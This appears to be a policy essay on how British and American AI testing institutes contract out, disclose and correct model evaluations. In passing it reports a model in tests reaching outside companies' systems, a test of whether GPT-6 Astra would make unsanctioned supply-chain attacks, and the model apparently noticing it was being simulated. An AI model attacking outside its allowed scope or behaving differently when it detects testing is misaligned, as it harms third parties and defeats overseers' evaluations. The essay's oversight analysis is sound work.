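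Liability is harder to settle because the victims had not signed a contract. A client and its supplier can agree on how to divide the cost, but the company whose database a model reached has to seek compensation from one of them or go to court. A cybersecurity executive made a related complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, pointing out that the American practices address the organisations running the tests and not those affected by them. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not tell The Record whether any victim was considering legal action.

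Suppose a government pays a supplier £300,000 for a cyber test, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at twice the fee. If the model does £2 million of damage to three companies' systems, the government can recover at most £600,000 from the supplier, so the other £1.4 million falls on the government, the victims or an insurer. An ordinary insurance policy might not cover damage from an AI agent that the supplier set up to carry out attacks, so the government should ask to see the policy's exclusions before the test.

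Removing the liability cap would give the supplier a stronger reason to check its connections. Irregular, which raised $80 million in 2025, could perhaps accept that risk, but a university group or a small nonprofit probably could not. If small evaluators left the market, governments and developers would depend even more on a few large suppliers, and a single fault would affect more of them. A government could instead cap a small supplier's liability and cover larger losses itself, if the supplier had carried out the agreed checks.

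## Who answers for findings in government assessments

The Irregular incidents left it unclear who should explain a failed test, and ordinary test results can raise the same problem. If a government publishes a score on questions that a contractor wrote, someone has to explain the score, defend it and correct it if it is wrong.

Researchers already rely on government assessments. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses evaluations by AISI and CAISI as its main evidence that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was better at hacking than rival models, because both bodies test models independently of developers. To judge how independent the tests were, readers have to find out who made them.

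### What four assessments disclose

The table compares four published assessments. According to AISI's *Blog*, the British and American institutes released the oldest, a joint report on OpenAI's o1 model, on 18 December 2024, a month after a similar report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the second, CAISI (2026) compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. The third is AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In the fourth, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether OpenAI's model would attack outside software projects during a simulated hacking exercise.

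| | o1, joint report, December 2024 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, AISI, April 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, AISI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names outside authors of tests? | Yes, for public tests | Yes, for several tests | No | Yes, one affiliate and the makers of the simulation software |
| Separates their work from the institute's? | Yes, and separates the two institutes' tests | Yes, marks which tests CAISI developed | No | In part; gives affiliations but not who did what |
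| States its limits? | Yes | Some, mostly technical | Yes | Yes, in a separate section |
| Releases data? | Scores | Scores and an outline of the method | Scores and charts | Scores, excerpts and five sample scenarios |
| Says how to get an error corrected? | No known procedure | No | No | No, but describes a problem with earlier results |

The o1 report named the makers of public tests such as Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. FutureHouse, which wrote LAB-Bench, had worked for AISI under contract earlier that year. The institutes had little time with the model and called their findings preliminary.

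CAISI was also fairly clear about where its tests came from. It built one of its cyber tests from 285 challenges on an Arizona State University platform, and wrote a software test called PortBench itself. It credited another test, FrontierScience, to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 scored highest on it with 79%, ahead of DeepSeek's 74%. The comparison may be fair, and FrontierScience was only one of nine tests in the main table, but readers can take OpenAI's role into account only because CAISI disclosed it.

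Souly and colleagues disclosed a similar overlap in the other direction. For AISI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, they used Petri, a testing tool published by a competing developer, Anthropic, and mostly used Anthropic's Opus 5 to simulate the computers and people that Astra dealt with. Kai Fronsdal, whom AISI listed as an outside research affiliate, had also helped write Petri.

AISI disclosed less in its post on Mythos Preview, which said "we built" the 32-step corporate network that the model attacked and named no outside builder. But *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by the American security company SpecterOps, quotes AISI thanking the company for its expertise in "designing and building the cyber ranges" behind the same research. SpecterOps may well be the company that DSIT's 2025 notice listed as SpecOpsInc, since both built business networks for AISI. AISI's web page for the underlying paper, *Measuring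 AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, lists no authors, though the paper itself may well name them.

By December 2026 AISI was naming the company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI credited SpecterOps with helping to build Zero Energy, a better-defended network on which it tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and said that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the network's security design. On 5 November, 26 days before AISI published the results, SpecterOps (2026) had announced that it was joining OpenAI's partner network to bring OpenAI's security tools to its customers. There is no evidence that this affected the test, but readers would have had no reason to ask whether it did unless they knew that SpecterOps had worked on the range.

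Naming a supplier doesn't establish who was responsible for a mistake. A wrongly configured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected systems from the start, although AISI had intended them to break into the outer machines first. AISI disclosed the error and plans to fix it in future versions, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Neither account explains whether AISI or SpecterOps set up the router. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, but those runs measured an attack from inside the network. It is unclear whether they would have got in without the error.

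### Correcting a published result

None of the four assessments gives readers a way to report an error. CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation on 1 May and marked it "Updated May 2" without explaining the change, which could have been anything from a spelling correction to a new score. A government could easily include a dated change log that describes each revision, as OpenAI does in its safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

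A government's result is harder to correct when it first appears in someone else's document. OpenAI's system card included early AISI results from the supply-chain test. Souly and colleagues later explained that in early versions of the test the model sometimes recognised that it was in a simulation, which may have changed its behaviour. They made the simulation more realistic and published new results on 28 September, 25 days after the card came out. Only OpenAI could change the card, and it is unclear whether it added AISI's caveat.

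Without detailed data, readers may also struggle to tell an error from a reasonable difference in method. CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, AISI put the gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both estimates could be right, because cyber had only a fifth of the weight in CAISI's overall measure, which also covered mathematics, science, software and abstract reasoning. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. To compare the two institutes' cyber results properly, an outsider would need each model's result on each task.

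An institute could release these results under code numbers and keep the tasks secret. A statistician could then check the arithmetic, but only someone with access to the tasks could find an error in the answer key.

The Information Quality Act, passed in 2000, requires American federal agencies to let affected people request corrections to information the agencies have published, though CAISI didn't mention this on the page. NIST has its own procedure for these requests, with a right of appeal, and DeepSeek could presumably use it to dispute a CAISI score. But NIST would be judging its own centre's work, and American courts have generally refused to review such decisions.

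### Work reserved for government employees

American law limits what CAISI can hand over to a contractor. Only government employees may perform an inherently governmental function, meaning work so closely tied to the public interest that a private company should not do it. Under a 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office, some functions qualify by their nature, such as commanding troops. Others qualify because the person doing them uses discretion that could commit the government to one course of action over others.

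A second category covers work closely associated with these functions. Contractors may do this work, but the agency must first consider using its own employees. If the agency hires a contractor, it must limit the contractor's discretion and have enough qualified staff to supervise the work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long listed examples, including analyses that officials will use to develop policy, inspection services, and work that gives a contractor access to other companies' confidential information.

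The examples don't mention AI model tests. Under the general rules, the main steps would probably fall as follows:

- Writing a test is usually ordinary contract work. It becomes closely associated work if the contractor also helps decide which dangers the government should worry about.
- Grading answers is ordinary work if the contractor follows a fixed marking scheme. It is closer to inspection if experts use their own judgement, and it may give them confidential information if the model is unreleased.
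- Drafting a report is closely associated work if officials will use its analysis to make policy. An official has to be able to understand the draft and change its conclusions.
- Judging a risk is inherently governmental if the judgement commits the government to something. The NSA director's decision that a model is a "covered frontier model" would almost certainly qualify.

CAISI's own judgements are harder to classify under the rule because nobody has to act on them. The rule's purpose still seems to me to cover them, since investors, developers and foreign governments will treat a published CAISI finding as the view of the United States. A lawyer could argue that a contractor who concludes that a model is dangerous hasn't committed the government to anything, but I think that reading is too narrow.

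The White House letter also described "critical functions", which an agency needs to keep control of its mission. Contractors can do some of this work if the agency keeps enough skilled employees of its own. Interpreting test results would be an obvious candidate for a critical function at CAISI. Automated tests alone cannot support strong claims, as the AI Security Institute warned in 2024, so someone has to weigh the scores against other evidence.

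The acquisition regulation has also long required agencies to make sure contractors' reports are labeled as contractor products, or to disclose the contractor's part some other way. If CAISI applied this rule to its published evaluations, readers would learn who wrote and graded each test. The rule covers service contracts, so it wouldn't apply to unpaid research agreements like the one behind DualChem, though Scale published that test under its own name.

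### Who can demand an explanation

An institute may not explain a finding, even a clearly labelled one, unless outsiders can ask about it. The main ways of asking give them access to different information.

| Route | What it can do | Effect of contractor confidentiality | Effect of classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspector general | Audit CAISI and subpoena documents from contractors | Seldom stops the audit, but may keep details out of the public report | Auditors need clearances; the public may get only a summary |
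| US Congress | Question officials, hold hearings and issue subpoenas through committees | A contractor may hold out until it receives a subpoena | Members may get a secret briefing they cannot repeat |
| US records request | Obtain an agency's records | Blocks trade secrets and much other private business information | Blocks properly classified records |
| UK ministers and Parliament | Make a minister explain a finding or correct the record | A minister may refuse to give commercial details | A minister may refuse; a special committee oversees the intelligence agencies |
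| UK National Audit Office | Examine whether DSIT spent its money well | Auditors can usually see the contract, but may not publish all of it | Details may stay out of the published report |
| UK information request | Obtain information that DSIT holds or that others hold for it | May block it if disclosure would harm a company or breach a confidence | Blocks information from intelligence agencies, including the NCSC |
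| EU hearing and court review | Let a developer contest a finding and a court overturn a fine | May limit how much of a test the developer sees | Makes evidence hard to use, because the developer must be able to answer it |

The Commerce Department's inspector general could find out whether NIST paid for work it never received, or whether officials ignored a conflict of interest. Auditors are less likely to notice a wrong answer in a virology test without help from a virologist. Inspectors general also work inside the executive branch, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

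Congress can ask broader questions. The Commerce secretary gives CAISI its directives, and NIST said CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect them. A committee could therefore ask the secretary why CAISI tests for some dangers and not others. The exemptions in the records law don't allow an agency to withhold information from Congress. However, a senator without a committee's support can only write a letter, which may go unanswered.

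Public records requests are least effective when the contractor keeps the evidence. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that research data belonging to a federally funded group were not agency records, even though the agency had the right to obtain them. If a contractor grades 500 answers for CAISI and delivers only a spreadsheet of scores, a journalist might get the spreadsheet but not the answers. If the contract required the contractor to hand over the answers and the graders' notes, they would become agency records, though CAISI might still withhold the dangerous parts.

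Britain's Freedom of Information Act goes further, because it covers information that someone else holds on a public authority's behalf. If AISI's contractor kept the 500 answers for AISI, a requester could ask DSIT for them. DSIT could refuse on commercial or security grounds, and the requester could then appeal to the Information Commissioner, and after that to a tribunal.

British ministers have also associated themselves with AISI's findings, which makes it harder for them to avoid questions. In DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented the institute's first report on AI trends as proof that the government takes the subject seriously. AISI gave its Zero Energy findings to the Prime Minister before publishing them on 1 December 2026, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin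 en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The day before publication, the Prime Minister said it was time to set a clear limit to keep people in control of AI. The test range had a faulty router, so Members of Parliament could fairly ask how much of that argument depended on results from it.

The National Audit Office can examine whether AISI's contracts were good value, but it does not decide whether the government's policy was right. It would be well placed to ask why DSIT spent £2.3 million through Smarter Society and what tests the department received. Its findings go to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which can question DSIT's most senior official in public.

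The EU gives the developer the strongest protection. The developer can comment on the Commission's preliminary findings and, if the Commission still imposes a fine, challenge it before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. If the Commission relied on a contractor's test, it has to defend that test in court as its own evidence.

These rights mainly help developers that think a finding is too harsh. A citizen who thinks the AI Office was too lenient has no similar right to a hearing. They could request documents, but the Commission may refuse if releasing them would harm an investigation or a company's commercial interests. They could also complain to the European Ombudsman, but its recommendations are not binding.

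### The intelligent customer

All these routes assume that someone in government can answer the questions. Nuclear regulators have a principle for this. In Britain, a company licensed to run a nuclear site remains responsible for safety even if contractors do the work. The Office for Nuclear Regulation therefore expects the company to be an "intelligent customer", with enough skilled staff to know what it needs, specify the work, supervise it and judge the result. Site operators also keep a record, known as the nuclear baseline, of the posts and skills they need to stay safe, and they have to assess the effect of cutting any of those posts before they do so.

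The International Atomic Energy Agency applies a similar principle to regulators themselves. Regulators may take outside advice but remain responsible for their decisions, and they need enough expertise of their own to make them. This version fits a state testing institute more closely.

An institute would need staff to specify a test that fits the threat, check what the supplier delivers, and reject poor work. Rejection is probably the hardest task, because the institute has to prove its case to a supplier who wants to be paid.

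Suppose a contract for 300 chemistry questions lets the institute reject the set if more than 5% of the listed answers are wrong. The institute's chemist checks 30 questions at random and finds three errors, or 10%. The supplier can reply that a set with exactly 5% errors would produce at least three in such a sample about one time in five. If the chemist checks 100 questions and finds ten errors, that chance falls to less than 1%, and the supplier's reply is much weaker. At 20 minutes per question, the larger check takes about 33 hours, or most of a working week, so in practice the institute can use its right to reject the work only if it can spare a chemist for that long.

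Both institutes have shown some of these skills. CAISI reran one public science test on DeepSeek V4 Pro and reproduced the developer's score, which made it less likely that CAISI had set up the model wrongly. It also chose its tests before seeing the results. AISI identified the faulty router and the unrealistic early simulations, and explained both in public. It is much less clear whether either has ever rejected a contractor's work, since neither has published such a case.

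A nuclear-style baseline could make this easier to judge. AISI might record that it needs at least two people who can check a virology test and two who can rebuild a cyber range. If one of them left, AISI would have to replace them or stop buying that kind of test. Parliament could also use the list to see when the institute had become dependent on a supplier. Recruitment would still be difficult, and a small institute like CAISI might be unable to meet its own baseline in several subjects.

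### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, show what can happen when a government depends on work it cannot properly check. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a false sensor reading caused a system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but American law let it delegate much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500. Boeing first said MCAS could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the system act at low speeds, but key FAA engineers did not learn the full extent of the change.

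In October 2019, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's work was adequate. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information, and that some Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA had failed to pass on what they knew. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

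The change to MCAS has a parallel in AI testing. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of its model and that the released version had stricter safeguards. That change may well have made the model safer, but a developer could also train a model further or give it new tools after the test. An institute that didn't understand the change would then have a finding about a different product. A contract or access agreement should therefore require notice of later changes, and the institute needs someone who can tell whether they matter.

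The comparison is limited because Boeing was checking its own aircraft, which is much closer to a developer testing its own model than to SecureBio or Hack The Box working for a government. The FAA could also refuse to certify an aircraft, while AISI and CAISI do not license models. Aviation has established standards and decades of accident data, so inquiries could compare what the FAA did with what it should have done. Frontier model testing has no comparable agreed methods.

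The inquiries into the 737 MAX crashes did not show that delegation always fails. The FAA had used it for decades while flying became very safe. In December 2020, Congress kept the system but tightened it, for example by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it. More in-house work would not have solved everything either, since the FAA made a poor decision even when its own analysts saw the danger. After the first crash, they estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash followed three months later.

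### The review of AISI's own methods

AISI has paid an outsider to check at least part of its work. On 2 October 2025, DSIT signed a contract with SaferAI, a Paris nonprofit, for a "Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies" (DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, 2025). The contract was worth £63,542.92, about 0.3% of the total listed value of AISI's known testing contracts. At an assumed £1,000 a day, that would pay for about 13 weeks of one person's work, which could be enough to review written methods but probably not to repeat many tests.

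DSIT awarded the contract without competition, saying that only SaferAI could do the work for technical reasons. It didn't explain those reasons. SaferAI specialises in assessing how AI developers manage risk, so it was a plausible choice, but other organisations also have experience in this field. The notice is titled "Justification", so someone searching for AISI by title would miss it.

The review does not appear to have been published. DSIT's notice doesn't mention publication, and AISI's list of blog posts up to late October 2026 has no entry for it. It is unclear whether AISI changed its methods as a result. SaferAI has since become a partner in the group that designs chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests for the European Commission, so lessons from the review may influence European methods before the British public can read them.

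Some of the review may be too sensitive to release, particularly if it describes AISI's threat models. AISI could still publish the main recommendations and say which ones it accepted. If it doesn't, anyone can ask DSIT for the review under the Freedom of Information Act, and DSIT would have to release it or give a legal reason for refusing.
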